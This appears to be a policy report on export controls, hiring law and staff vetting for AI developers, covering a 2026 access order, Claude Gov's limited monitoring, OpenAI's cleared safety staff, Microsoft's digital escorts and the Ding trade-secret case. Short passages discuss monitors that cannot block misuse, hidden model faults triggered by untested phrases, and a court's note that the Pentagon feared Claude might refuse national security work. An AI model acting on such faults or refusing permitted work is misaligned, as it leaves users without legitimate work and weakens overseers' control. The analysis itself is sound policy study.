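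A year later BIS exempted individuals who worked for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries. ASML's American engineers no longer needed separate permission just because they were American, although ASML still had to obey the controls on its machines. From then on, the limit mainly affected Americans who worked for Chinese companies.

BIS said in its 2023 report that China's main chipmakers had scaled back their development and production plans after the October 2022 controls. Those controls restricted machines, parts and chips as well as American staff, so nobody can tell how much of the cutback came from the loss of staff.

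The same package treated foreign staff in the United States leniently. BIS added new controls on the technology for advanced chips and the machines that make them, but exempted deemed exports. A Chinese engineer in Oregon could therefore see the newly controlled technology without a licence, even though an American engineer in Wuhan had to stop work that same week. Scott reports that officials decided the security benefit of employing foreign talent outweighed the risk that some of these people would illegally send technology to China.

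The inspector general did not dispute that decision but warned in October 2023 that BIS had no plan for the risk. BIS replied that companies already limited access and vetted their employees, and that they had strong reasons to protect their secrets. However, BIS had no programme to check whether those safeguards worked. The GAO had found a similar weakness in 2002, when officials attached security conditions to nearly every deemed-export licence but did not regularly visit companies to check compliance.

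When BIS asked for public comments, most commenters supported the exemption, warning that licences would hamper recruitment, force companies to remove experienced staff and disrupt their planning. BIS kept the exemption and in 2024 agreed to give companies more guidance on preventing leaks. Lutnick's order of June 2026 imposed on Anthropic's staff the kind of licence requirement that officials had decided not to impose on chip industry staff.

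### Why space and defence companies hire only US persons

ITAR covers rockets and many spacecraft parts, and the State Department has to approve a foreign employee's access to technical data about them. An application for a Chinese engineer will probably be refused. It is also harder to limit a foreign employee to uncontrolled work in a rocket factory than in an office, because the employee may learn controlled details by looking at the hardware.

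A mistake can cost a company far more under export law than under discrimination law. In 2025 the maximum civil penalty for one ITAR violation was over $1.2 million. Commerce Department penalties can be much larger when a company makes many valuable shipments. In February 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security fined the toolmaker Applied Materials $252 million for sending equipment to a blacklisted customer. Employers who turned away refugees or green card holders have typically paid tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. A cautious manager therefore has good reason to exclude too many people rather than too few.

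Many companies advertise jobs only to US persons. That policy matches the export rules, though it excludes visa holders for whom the company might have got a licence. Employers get into clearer legal trouble when they write "US citizens" or "citizens and green card holders" instead, because this excludes refugees and people with asylum, who are allowed to see the same technology as citizens.

### What federal law forbids

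The main statute is 8 USC 1324b. In 1986, Congress began to penalise employers for hiring people without permission to work. It feared that employers would respond by avoiding anyone who seemed foreign, so it also passed section 1324b that year.

An employer with at least four employees may not dismiss or refuse to hire a protected individual because of citizenship status. The protected group consists of US citizens and nationals, most people who recently received green cards, refugees and people with asylum. It excludes visa holders, as well as permanent residents who wait too long to apply for citizenship.

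| Applicant | Needs a licence to see controlled technology | Protected from citizenship discrimination in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen born in China | No | Yes |
| Green card holder who applies for citizenship in time | No | Yes |
| Green card holder who misses the time limit | No | No |
| Refugee or person with asylum | No | Yes |
| Chinese citizen on an H-1B visa | Often | No |

The law also protects everyone in the table from discrimination based on national origin, meaning the country a person or their family comes from. At companies with 15 or more employees, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 provides this protection, which covers pay, duties and other conditions of work as well as hiring. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that refusing to hire non-citizens is not in itself national-origin discrimination under Title VII. But a company that refuses to hire a US citizen because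 they were born in China breaks the law. Some federal courts also read an older civil rights statute, section 1981 of title 42, as protecting non-citizens from discrimination by private employers, so a blanket refusal to hire visa holders carries some legal risk.

Section 1324b also limits how an employer checks a new employee's permission to work. The employee chooses which acceptable documents to show, and the employer may not demand others in order to discriminate. This protection covers visa holders too.

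The statute has an exception for citizenship requirements that an employer must impose to comply with a law, regulation, executive order or government contract. In guidance first issued in April 2023, the Justice Department reminded employers, who have often assumed otherwise, that export law usually does not fall under this exception, because it contains no hiring requirement. The department also advised employers to keep export checks separate from checks of permission to work, and to store the documents separately.

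By then it had settled several cases in which employers misread ITAR. In 2018 the law firm Clifford Chance paid $132,000 after keeping non-citizens and dual citizens off a project involving ITAR documents. Honda Aircraft paid about $45,000 in 2019 over job advertisements that required a particular citizenship status. In 2021 the rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid about $37,000 after considering only US citizens for 12 mechanics' jobs.

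### General Motors and SpaceX

General Motors hired non-citizens but combined its export check with its check of their permission to work. The Justice Department found that this led the company to demand specific and unnecessary documents from new non-citizen employees. Green card holders had to show an unexpired foreign passport as a condition of employment, although export law treats them like citizens and they can prove their right to work in other ways.

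In April 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000, separate the two checks and train its staff. A company can therefore break the law even if it intends to hire someone and only wants to know whether they need a licence. Demanding a passport can also keep some immigrants out of a job, because they can't safely ask their former government to renew one.

The Justice Department made a much broader accusation in August 2023, when it sued SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. The department alleged that from September 2018 to May 2022 SpaceX discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying and refused to consider or hire them. The company's job advertisements had stated that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and green card holders. Musk had written on Twitter in 2020 that "US law requires at least a green card to be hired at SpaceX".

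According to the complaint, SpaceX made more than 10,000 hires in that period, but only one was of a person who had said in the application that they had asylum, and that hire came after the company learned of the investigation. The affected jobs included cooks, baristas and dishwashers as well as engineers. Even if the company had been right about export law, it would have been hard to justify the restriction for jobs such as dishwashing, which are unlikely to require access to rocket designs.

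SpaceX denied discriminating. It said it hired the best candidates regardless of citizenship status, had hired hundreds of non-citizens, and faced severe penalties if it broke export law. A low number of hires does not prove discrimination unless one knows how many qualified refugees applied. But the advertisements and Musk's statement were themselves evidence, since they told refugees that they could not get a job.

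SpaceX also argued in a Texas federal court that the Justice Department's administrative judges, who hear section 1324b cases, held their posts unconstitutionally. In November 2023 the court found that SpaceX was likely to win on this point and halted the administrative case. In February 2025, after President Trump had returned to office and made Musk an adviser, the Justice Department moved to drop the case permanently without giving a public reason.

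No judge decided whether SpaceX had broken the law, so its hiring practice is not a safe model for other companies. The statute has not changed, and a rejected refugee can still file a charge and pursue the case even if the Justice Department declines to. Another company could raise SpaceX's constitutional argument, which no final judgment in the SpaceX case resolved.

### Restricting access instead of hiring

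An employer can obey both sets of laws by restricting access to controlled technology rather than hiring by nationality. The chip company in Oregon would work out which jobs involve controlled technology, choose its candidate on merit, and then check whether that person needs a licence. If so, it would apply for one and give the new employee other work until it receives a decision. A cook or an accountant who never sees a controlled design needs no export check.

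This is easier for a large company than for a small one. A start-up whose 12 engineers all work on one rocket engine may have no other work for a foreign engineer who has to wait six months. It can probably limit those jobs to US persons without breaking the citizenship provision of section 1324b, because that provision does not protect visa holders. It still has to consider refugees, and it may not reject naturalised citizens because of where they were born.

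### When an order arrives overnight

An AI developer that receives an order like Lutnick's on a Friday evening must identify which employees are foreign persons before it can let anyone keep using the model. The obvious source is Form I-9, on which every new employee states their right to work. But refugees and people with asylum tick the same box as visa holders, the one for non-citizens authorised to work. If the company sorts its staff by that box, it will bar people whom the order does not cover. If it guesses from names or birthplaces, it will also bar US citizens and probably break Title VII.

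A safer method is to suspend everyone's access for the night and ask all employees whether they belong to any of the groups that count as US persons. This interrupts some work, but it treats citizens and refugees alike. The company can restore access as people answer, and keep the answers separate from the I-9 forms. It should ask for further proof only where export law gives it a reason to, and should not demand a foreign passport from a green card holder.

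The order restricts access to a model, so it gives the company no reason to dismiss foreign employees. They can work on other models or on tasks that need no restricted access. If the company runs out of such work, labour rules generally still require it to pay employees on H-1B visas. Dismissal would be far worse for them than for a citizen, because they would usually have at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave the country.

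Licences would have come too late to help in June 2026. If Anthropic had applied on Monday, June 15, and BIS had taken its 2025 average of 62 days, the answers would have arrived on August 16. The controls ended on June 30, and an employee dismissed on the night of the order would have reached the 60-day limit on August 11. Volume could also be a problem, because a developer with 500 foreign employees would have to file 500 applications, about a third of the worldwide total for deemed exports in 2022, with an agency that was already behind. Officials could instead exempt the whole staff in one letter, as Lutnick eventually did for Mythos 5.

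Recruiters can still consider foreign candidates while the order lasts, since most jobs at an AI developer do not depend entirely on one model. They can mention in advertisements that some work may require an export licence. If a job consists only of work on the restricted model and the government is refusing licences, the company has a strong case for limiting the job to US persons, but it could not limit it to citizens unless a law or government contract required that.

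## Military AI work that requires cleared staff

The government reserves classified networks for people who have a security clearance and need the particular information for their work. An American researcher without a clearance therefore can't read what an intelligence analyst asks an AI model on such a network. No export licence would let a foreign engineer at a chip company read it either, although a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security can let that engineer see a controlled design.

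A clearance rule also applies at a different stage from the June 2026 export order. Uncleared staff can help build a model and test it at the company, but they may no longer be able to observe it once the military starts using it.

### How Claude runs on military systems

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used Claude Gov, versions of Anthropic's Claude models for national security work, since March 2025. It gets the models through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic described this arrangement in a lawsuit against the government, and the government did not dispute it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the details.

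Anthropic trains a model and gives it to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test the model before the Pentagon approves it for use. After that the model does not change, and Anthropic cannot switch it off or read what users type. Even a small correction requires training a new model, which has to pass the same tests.

The law also restricts who can examine a model's mistakes on a classified network. Suppose an analyst pastes a secret report into Claude and asks for a summary. The prompt is classified, and so is any summary that repeats the report's secrets. If Claude gets a name wrong, the analyst can't email the classified example to Anthropic. To look at it, an Anthropic engineer would need a clearance at the right level, an official reason to see the report and permission to use the network.

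### Monitoring, failures and tests

The safeguards on Anthropic's commercial models can detect use that the company considers harmful as it happens, and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a much weaker monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and who reads them is not public.

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and could not see whether users followed them. In April 2026, it told a federal appeals court that it had no "kill switch" for a deployed model, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

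A company could monitor a classified deployment itself if the government gave its cleared staff access. But monitoring a system around the clock takes about five people per post, and all five would need clearances. Uncleared colleagues who monitor the commercial product could not fill in for them.

Investigating a failure is also harder on a classified network. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using a commercial version of Claude that refused some of its prompts. Once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with the government and its partners to fix it. If the same thing happened on a classified network, the engineers would have to rely on a user's description. The user could invent a harmless prompt to try to reproduce the failure, but that prompt might not trigger it if the failure depended on a detail in the secret text.

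A developer that cannot see its model at work has few ways to find out how it performed other than asking, and asking can lead officials to distrust the developer. An Anthropic executive once raised a question with a military software supplier about Claude's use in an operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection, but officials still cited the question as a reason to distrust the company. The court found nothing in the government's record to show whether the executive doubted Claude's abilities, objected on moral or legal grounds, or had some other concern.

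The Pentagon and the cloud companies test each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with earlier measurements and with human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, though it responds to the Pentagon's feedback. One advantage is that the testers know what the military needs, and another is that they did not build the model. However, the people who know the model's weaknesses best don't choose the tests. The uranium plant at Oak Ridge had a similar problem during the Second World War, when the workers who stored the uranium did not know what could make it dangerous.

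Anthropic's uncleared researchers can still study the same model in their own offices with made-up material. They would probably find general faults, but could miss one that appears only with real military documents.

### OpenAI's cleared engineers and researchers

OpenAI announced a different arrangement in February 2026. Under *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), its models run only in the cloud, and the company keeps control of the "safety stack", the safeguards around them. OpenAI can run and update its own classifiers to detect forbidden uses. It promised that cleared engineers would help the government use the models, with "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". Alignment researchers study how to make a model act as its developers intend.

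If this works as described, it could solve much of the problem, because a cleared researcher could examine a failure where it happened and update a classifier without waiting for a new model. OpenAI argued that other developers had relied mainly on usage policies to prevent misuse. The court's account of Claude Gov partly supports that claim, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. But the court also described Anthropic's training of the model as a separate safeguard.

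| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Can the company read users' prompts? | No | Not public |
| Can it change the safeguards after deployment? | No | Yes |
| What do its cleared staff do? | Not public | Engineers help users; safety and alignment researchers are "in the loop" |
| How many cleared staff does it have? | Not public | Not public |

OpenAI does not explain whether having its researchers "in the loop" means that they read every prompt, only those that a classifier flags, or just a periodic report. It is also unclear whether they can stop a use that they think breaks the agreement, although the company says it could end the contract if the government violated its terms. OpenAI has published only extracts from the contract. A few days after the announcement, it added that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need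 a separate agreement.

Security clearances generally go only to citizens, so many of OpenAI's researchers cannot do work that requires one. Export law allows an alignment researcher with a green card to work on a model's weights, but that researcher could not investigate how the same model failed on a classified network. Cleared researchers cannot share the classified material they see with uncleared colleagues. For example, they could report that the model tends to invent names in long summaries but could not hand over the summaries, which the colleagues might need to find the cause.

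### Waiting for a clearance

A company needs its own approval, called a facility clearance, before its staff can do classified work. Officials examine the company's ownership and foreign ties as well as its security. Anthropic's vetting for a Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Once a company is cleared, its employees still each need a separate investigation.

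In 2004 Congress set a target of deciding 90 percent of individual clearance applications within an average of 60 days. In early 2025 a Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average. At that pace, a researcher who applied when Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 would get a clearance in February 2027, five months after the company released its successor, Mythos 5.1. A company therefore has to apply before it knows which model the person will work on. But it can't apply for everyone in advance, because each applicant must have government work that requires access to classified information.

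To shorten the wait for everyone, the government has been replacing periodic reinvestigations of cleared people with continuous checks of their records, which should leave investigators more time for new applicants. It can also grant an interim clearance while an investigation continues. In March 2025, Anthropic asked the White House to speed up clearances for people in the AI industry. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 offered AI companies help with vetting, but passing a company's checks does not entitle anyone to classified information. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how long its researchers waited for clearances.

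Applicants for clearances also risk having their personal information stolen. According to ProPublica, about a decade ago hackers thought to work for the Chinese state stole the records of more than 22 million people, most of whom had applied for US clearances. A researcher worth recruiting as a spy might reasonably hesitate to add their foreign contacts and personal history to such files.

An employer that cannot wait for a clearance may hire someone who already has one, even if that person knows much less about the work. Microsoft's contractors did this for years.

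### Microsoft's digital escorts

Microsoft runs cloud systems for the Pentagon, whose rules allowed only US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents to handle its sensitive data on those systems. But many of the engineers who maintained Microsoft's cloud worked in China, India and Europe. Pentagon officials suggested hiring Americans to do the maintenance. Indy Crowley, who negotiated for Microsoft, told ProPublica that this would have made the service prohibitively expensive. From about 2016, the company instead used "digital escorts", people in the United States with security clearances who entered commands for the foreign engineers.

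The data was unclassified but included material that directly supported military operations. An engineer in China who wanted to repair a server first filed a request. An escort in the United States accepted it and met the engineer in an online call. The engineer briefly explained the job and sent the commands, which the escort copied into the Pentagon's system. Microsoft and the Pentagon's IT agency could therefore correctly say that the foreign engineers had no direct access.

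Escorts offered little protection if they could not understand the commands. One contractor, Insight Global, advertised for escorts at $18 an hour and required a Secret clearance, but listed technical skills only as preferred. An escort there said that people got the jobs "because they are cleared, not because they're software engineers". The contractor's team of about 50 handled hundreds of exchanges with engineers in China each month.

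Microsoft's online escorts had security clearances but often lacked technical expertise. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system, gave the example of a harmful program called "fix_servers.sh". The escort would see a reassuring name and have no idea what the program did. Microsoft needed the foreign engineers because only the people who worked on a cloud service knew enough to repair it. Government guidance for maintenance inside restricted offices already stated that escorts should be technically qualified.

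Insight Global replied that it assessed candidates' technical abilities and trained them. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped to design the arrangement, said that logs and other controls left minimal risk. Logs help investigators afterwards, but a harmful command will still run unless someone recognises it in time. Erickson also saw no extra threat from engineers based abroad and thought they could disrupt only a limited range of systems. It is hard to know whether any of these engineers ever attacked the Pentagon. Harry Coker, a former senior official at the CIA and the National Security Agency, said that as a spy he would have seen the arrangement as a way to get "extremely valuable access".

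Microsoft said it had told the government about the escorts. ProPublica found that a security plan Microsoft gave the Pentagon did not mention the company's operations in China or any foreign engineers. Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Pentagon systems in July 2025, soon after the first report.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that month that engineers "from any country" should never maintain the Pentagon's systems, ProPublica reported. The rules that followed in September were less strict. They banned staff based in China but let people from "non-adversarial countries" continue working under supervision, according to ProPublica. Escorts now had to be technically qualified in the system they were giving others access to. Companies also had to record the identities of the escort and the engineer, the engineer's country of origin and the commands they ran.

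In December 2025 Congress included a ban in the annual defence law, but accounts differ on whom it covers. ProPublica describes a ban on anyone based in China or another adversarial country, while GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* describes one on citizens of those countries. An American engineer in Beijing would be excluded only under ProPublica's description, and a Chinese citizen with a green card in Seattle only under GovWin IQ's.

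AI companies could easily end up with a similar arrangement. An uncleared safety researcher might write a program to look for a fault in a model on a classified network and ask a cleared colleague to run it. The colleague would need to understand the program well enough to be sure it did nothing else, and would have to check that the results contained no secrets before sending them back. OpenAI's plan to use cleared safety researchers would avoid this difficulty if the company has enough of them.

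### The Pentagon's argument about Anthropic's foreign staff

In the Microsoft case, the foreign engineers chose the commands that ran on the Pentagon's systems. The Pentagon later argued more broadly that Anthropic posed a risk simply by employing foreign staff, even though those staff had no access to the Pentagon's systems.

In late February 2026 Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued. On March 17 Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, filed a declaration saying that the company's foreign employees, including many from China, increased "the degree of adversarial risk", according to Verity News' *Pentagon*. He argued that China's National Intelligence Law might require the Chinese employees to help Beijing.

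Shopifreaks' *Pentagon flags Anthropic’s foreign workforce as a national security risk* (2026) reports that Michael acknowledged other leading AI companies also employ foreign staff, but said their leaders offset the risk through "consistently responsible and trustworthy behavior" in their dealings with the Pentagon. This weakens the argument, because if Chinese intelligence can put pressure on an engineer through relatives in China, it can do so regardless of the employer's relationship with the Pentagon. Trustworthy leaders may run better security, but Michael's comparison, as reported, concerned their conduct towards the government.

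Anthropic answered that the concern was overblown, according to Verity News. It pointed out that it had disrupted a Chinese espionage campaign on its platform the year before and had taken advanced security measures. The disruption shows that the company acts against Chinese spies among its customers, but it is weak evidence that the company could detect one on its staff.

The design of Claude Gov is a better answer to part of the argument, because nobody at Anthropic, foreign or not, can read the Pentagon's prompts or change a model already in use. An employee could still tamper with a model before delivery. The government told the court that AI models are opaque and that a new version could contain faults that are hard to detect. This worry is reasonable, since a hidden fault might appear only in response to a phrase that no tester tries. But it applies to every developer, and to citizens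 as well as foreigners. The Pentagon also accepted that OpenAI can update its safeguards after deployment, which is more continuing control than Anthropic ever had.

No court is known to have ruled on the foreign-workforce argument. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two separate legal powers, so the company sued in different courts. On August 27 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found one of the designations unlawful. Judge Rita Lin wrote that the government's whole rationale at the time was in Michael's four-page memorandum of March 2. The main risk it described was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during military operations, a claim the government had dropped by the time Lin ruled. Michael had also warned of hidden faults in the model and complained about Anthropic's contract terms, its public statements and its question about the military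 operation. Lin concluded that the only remaining factor unique to Anthropic was the government's lack of trust in the company. Her analysis does not mention foreign employees.

On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). That fear is about what the company might do and does not depend on its employees' nationality.

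The appeals court's decision lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for Pentagon work, although the judges delayed its effect, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal. Neither ruling stops the company from employing anyone. But if a court accepted Michael's argument about foreign staff, the Pentagon could use it against any AI developer with Chinese employees. A company that wanted military contracts would then have a strong reason to stop hiring them, even for work that requires no clearance.

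## Vetting individuals instead of excluding nationalities

The Pentagon treated Anthropic's Chinese employees as a risk because of their nationality. The main alternative is to vet each employee individually, with stricter checks for more dangerous access. Just Security published the fullest case for this in July 2026, shortly after the Commerce Department withdrew its order against Anthropic. The essay proposes making the checks part of a technology control plan, which chipmakers and defence contractors already use. The hardest problem for such a plan is theft by employees with authorized access, as happened at Google.

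### The theft from Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. Three years later, while a Chinese start-up was trying to recruit him, he began copying confidential files about the data centres where Google trains large AI models. The files described the hardware and the software that runs it, according to The Standard's *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*.

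By April 2023 Ding had uploaded more than 2,000 pages to a personal cloud account. According to his indictment, he pasted text from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs before uploading them, which helped him avoid detection. He negotiated to become the start-up's chief technology officer, then founded his own company and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) summarises the trial evidence.

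In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts on August 20 because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria found no sign at trial that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding wanted "to make money off the Chinese government".

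Ding's trade-secret convictions stand. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that he was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

A bar on foreign persons would have kept Ding away from the files unless he had a green card. A background check when Google hired him probably would not have stopped him, since he began stealing three years later. A rule against undisclosed second jobs, or an alarm when an employee uploads hundreds of pages to a private account, would have been more likely to stop him.

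The case is also weak evidence that China recruits spies inside AI companies. Ding applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai city government and wrote that he planned to help China gain internationally competitive computing power, but he approached the government himself, and nothing at the trial showed that officials had directed the theft. China openly recruits researchers through programmes such as Qiming. A check based on nationality would miss some of the people it pursues because, according to Just Security, they include leading researchers with no ties to China.

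Excluding only nationals of rivals such as China would also miss thieves from allied countries. Peter Williams, an Australian who worked for a US defence contractor, stole eight exploits for unknown software flaws between 2022 and 2025. In February 2026 the US government imposed sanctions on a Russian broker over the theft (State Department, *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates*, 2026).

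### Access tiers and logs

According to its *Deemed Export FAQs*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) looks for six elements in a technology control plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. An AI developer's information security section would specify where the company keeps the weights and who may query an unreleased model. For self-evaluation, the company could have some of its staff try to reach material they should not be able to see.

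Personnel screening would depend on what each employee can do. The tiers below follow Just Security, with examples of jobs added.

| Access | Check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Immigration status and government lists of restricted people | Salesperson |
| Querying unreleased models, or testing for chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber dangers | A deeper review of contacts with countries of concern | Safety tester |
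| Moving raw weights or disabling safeguards | An assessment of foreign ties and finances, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous checks | Engineer who manages the weights |

Under the June 2026 order, a Chinese citizen on a visa needed a licence for any use of Mythos 5. The same person could do a sales job under the tiers after a brief check, and could in principle test unreleased models after a longer one. The company would reserve its most intrusive checks for the few people who could do the most damage. But the middle tier may be much larger than it looks, because engineers in many parts of an AI company use models before release.

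Companies in other industries log who opened which file, but an AI developer needs to log more because a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file. Just Security therefore recommends logging both prompts and answers. If a foreign tester unexpectedly obtains a working exploit, the company can use the log to tell the government exactly what the tester saw. Because the log then contains the exploit, the company has to restrict who can read it.

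Logging prompts also deters misuse, but it would not have stopped Ding, who stole documents. A prompt log also would not reveal an engineer who photographs a screen or remembers a training method.

### The test of "substantive contacts"

The middle tier borrows from section 126.18 of ITAR, the export rules for weapons. It lets foreign companies share American technical data with employees from third countries without asking the State Department to approve each one. The section does not cover staff at a US laboratory, so Anthropic could use it as a model for its own checks but not to avoid a licence.

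The State Department created the exemption in 2011. Earlier rules had effectively forced foreign companies to collect their employees' nationalities and countries of birth, which conflicted with privacy and labour laws abroad, according to Akin Gump's *New ITAR Exemption for Dual and Third Country National Employees* (2011).

An employer can rely on a security clearance from its own government. Otherwise, it must screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries, including China, and have the employee sign a non-disclosure agreement. The contacts listed in eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees* include regular travel to such a country, continuing contact with its nationals, business relationships, a home there, pay from there and continued allegiance to it. Nationality alone does not bar an employee,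 but substantive contacts with the most restricted countries create a presumption of risk unless the State Department decides otherwise.

Two Canadian engineers who were born in China could get different results. One left as a child, knows nobody there, and would pass. The other phones a parent in Chengdu every week. A strict employer could fail this engineer, because the test counts continuing contact with Chinese nationals and makes no exception for relatives. A rule based on birthplace would treat both engineers the same way. The test can distinguish between them, but immigrants will still fail it far more often than other people.

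How often they fail depends on the employer. DDTC, the State Department office that runs ITAR, called substantive contact "a discretionary standard" in its guidance and told companies to ask it about a doubtful case only as a last resort. The regulation also requires no check of contacts for employees who are nationals only of NATO or European Union members, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland, so even this model for individual vetting partly sorts people by nationality.

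### The federal adjudicative guidelines

For the top tier, Just Security recommends adapting Security Executive Agent Directive 4, which federal officials use to decide security clearances. The directive has 13 guidelines, and each lists facts that raise a concern and facts that reduce it. A parent in China raises a concern about foreign influence if the relationship makes pressure on the applicant more likely. Deep and long-standing ties to the United States reduce that concern. Officials resolve any remaining doubt against the applicant.

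A private company could not copy the whole directive. Some of its guidelines concern drinking and mental health, for example, and disability law limits what an employer may ask about these. Just Security lists three guidelines that a company could use: foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability. Financial vulnerability would apply equally to a US citizen with gambling debts, so a company that used these checks only on foreign staff would leave a large gap in its vetting. Such checks would not have covered Theodore Hall, the New York-born spy at Los Alamos.

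### The Security Level 5 proposals

A more demanding plan comes from the Security Level 5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with government specialists and security staff from AI companies. It is named after the highest level on a security scale that the RAND Corporation published in 2024. A company at this level could plausibly withstand attacks by the most capable states, which might spend years and up to $1 billion on an operation comparable to the work of 1,000 experts. The task force wants companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, and within six months of deciding to.

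The task force's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, from basic corporate access at level 1 to custody of the weights at level 5. Every employee fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the questionnaire for government clearance applicants. At the top two levels, investigators also interview the employee and people who know them.

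The rules on conduct become stricter at higher levels. At levels 1 and 2, employees sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept monitoring. From level 3, they must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From level 4, they must give notice of travel, and two people must approve critical operations. At level 5, employees also accept restrictions that continue after they leave. Only people at level 5 may enter the most secure areas unescorted, and at least two authorised people must be there at all times.

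The company repeats its checks every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5. If Google had rechecked Ding every 13 months from May 2019, the third check would have been in August 2022, while he was uploading the files, and the fourth in September 2023, the year he founded his company. Either check could have caught him if Google had asked about outside work and checked the answers against Chinese company records. The draft's limit on second jobs would also have given Google grounds to act before it could prove theft.

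This plan is far more intrusive than Just Security's, which requires little of most staff. An accountant who never uses an unreleased model would still have to give the company a detailed personal history. Those files would attract spies, as the government's own clearance files did.

AI companies already use some of these measures. When Anthropic tightened its security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it required two people to authorise access to the weights and limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold them. But it did not claim that this standard would stop a state that had compromised an insider. The Financial Times reported in June 2024 that Google and OpenAI had stepped up their vetting of staff and recruits because of concern about Chinese espionage.

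Security executives at Anthropic and OpenAI also contributed to the task force's work, though the draft states that they do not necessarily endorse all of it. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to resist a determined state. They suggest that the government may have to help through classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers.

### What the government has offered

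Some of that help could come from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026). It gave defence, energy and intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to develop partnerships with AI companies. The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, shared threat intelligence and joint security tests.

The agencies therefore do not have to help with vetting. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* notes that joining a partnership is also voluntary for companies. The memorandum does not describe a vetting procedure, set a standard for passing or state whether foreign employees are eligible. It also does not require the agencies to announce partnerships, so vetting could begin without public notice.

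The government could help most by checking information that companies cannot see. An employee might list a former classmate in Beijing as a friend, and only an intelligence agency would know that the classmate works for Chinese intelligence. Just Security suggests that the agency keep the evidence and send the company only a recommendation on access.

Keeping the recommendation confidential would protect the agency's sources but leave the employee with little to challenge. Someone who fails the government's own clearance process can generally get a written explanation and ask for a review. An engineer who loses access because of a confidential recommendation might get neither, unless the partnership agreement provided for them.

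Passing a check would not automatically satisfy export law either. If another order like the June letter required a licence for every foreign person, a company would still need one for an engineer who had passed every check. The Commerce Department would have to accept vetting as a condition for a licence or an exemption, as Lutnick could have done in the exemption of June 26.

### California law, records abroad and ITAR

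Most leading AI developers are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act regulates background reports that employers buy from outside investigators. The employer must tell the candidate in writing what the investigation covers, get written permission, and let the candidate request a copy.

Some state rules require companies to share an investigator's report with the job candidate, which is a problem if the report explains why the candidate is suspected of working for a foreign government. Lyons (2026), in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, argued that companies should not have to share a counterintelligence assessment with the candidate. Lyons is a former CIA officer who co-founded the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage. Just Security recommends that Congress override these state rules, but only for defined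 sensitive jobs in AI.

The right to a copy also protects candidates from mistakes. Many Chinese people have the same name when written in the Latin alphabet, so an investigator could easily confuse a candidate with a military scientist. The candidate could correct the mistake in minutes but would need to see the report to know about it. A narrower exception could let the employer withhold the investigator's sources but still require it to put the allegation to the candidate.

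Thiergart and colleagues list California's privacy laws and Illinois's law on biometric data, such as fingerprints, as possible legal obstacles to continuous monitoring. They also leave open how to give citizens of other countries a check equivalent to the one for Americans.

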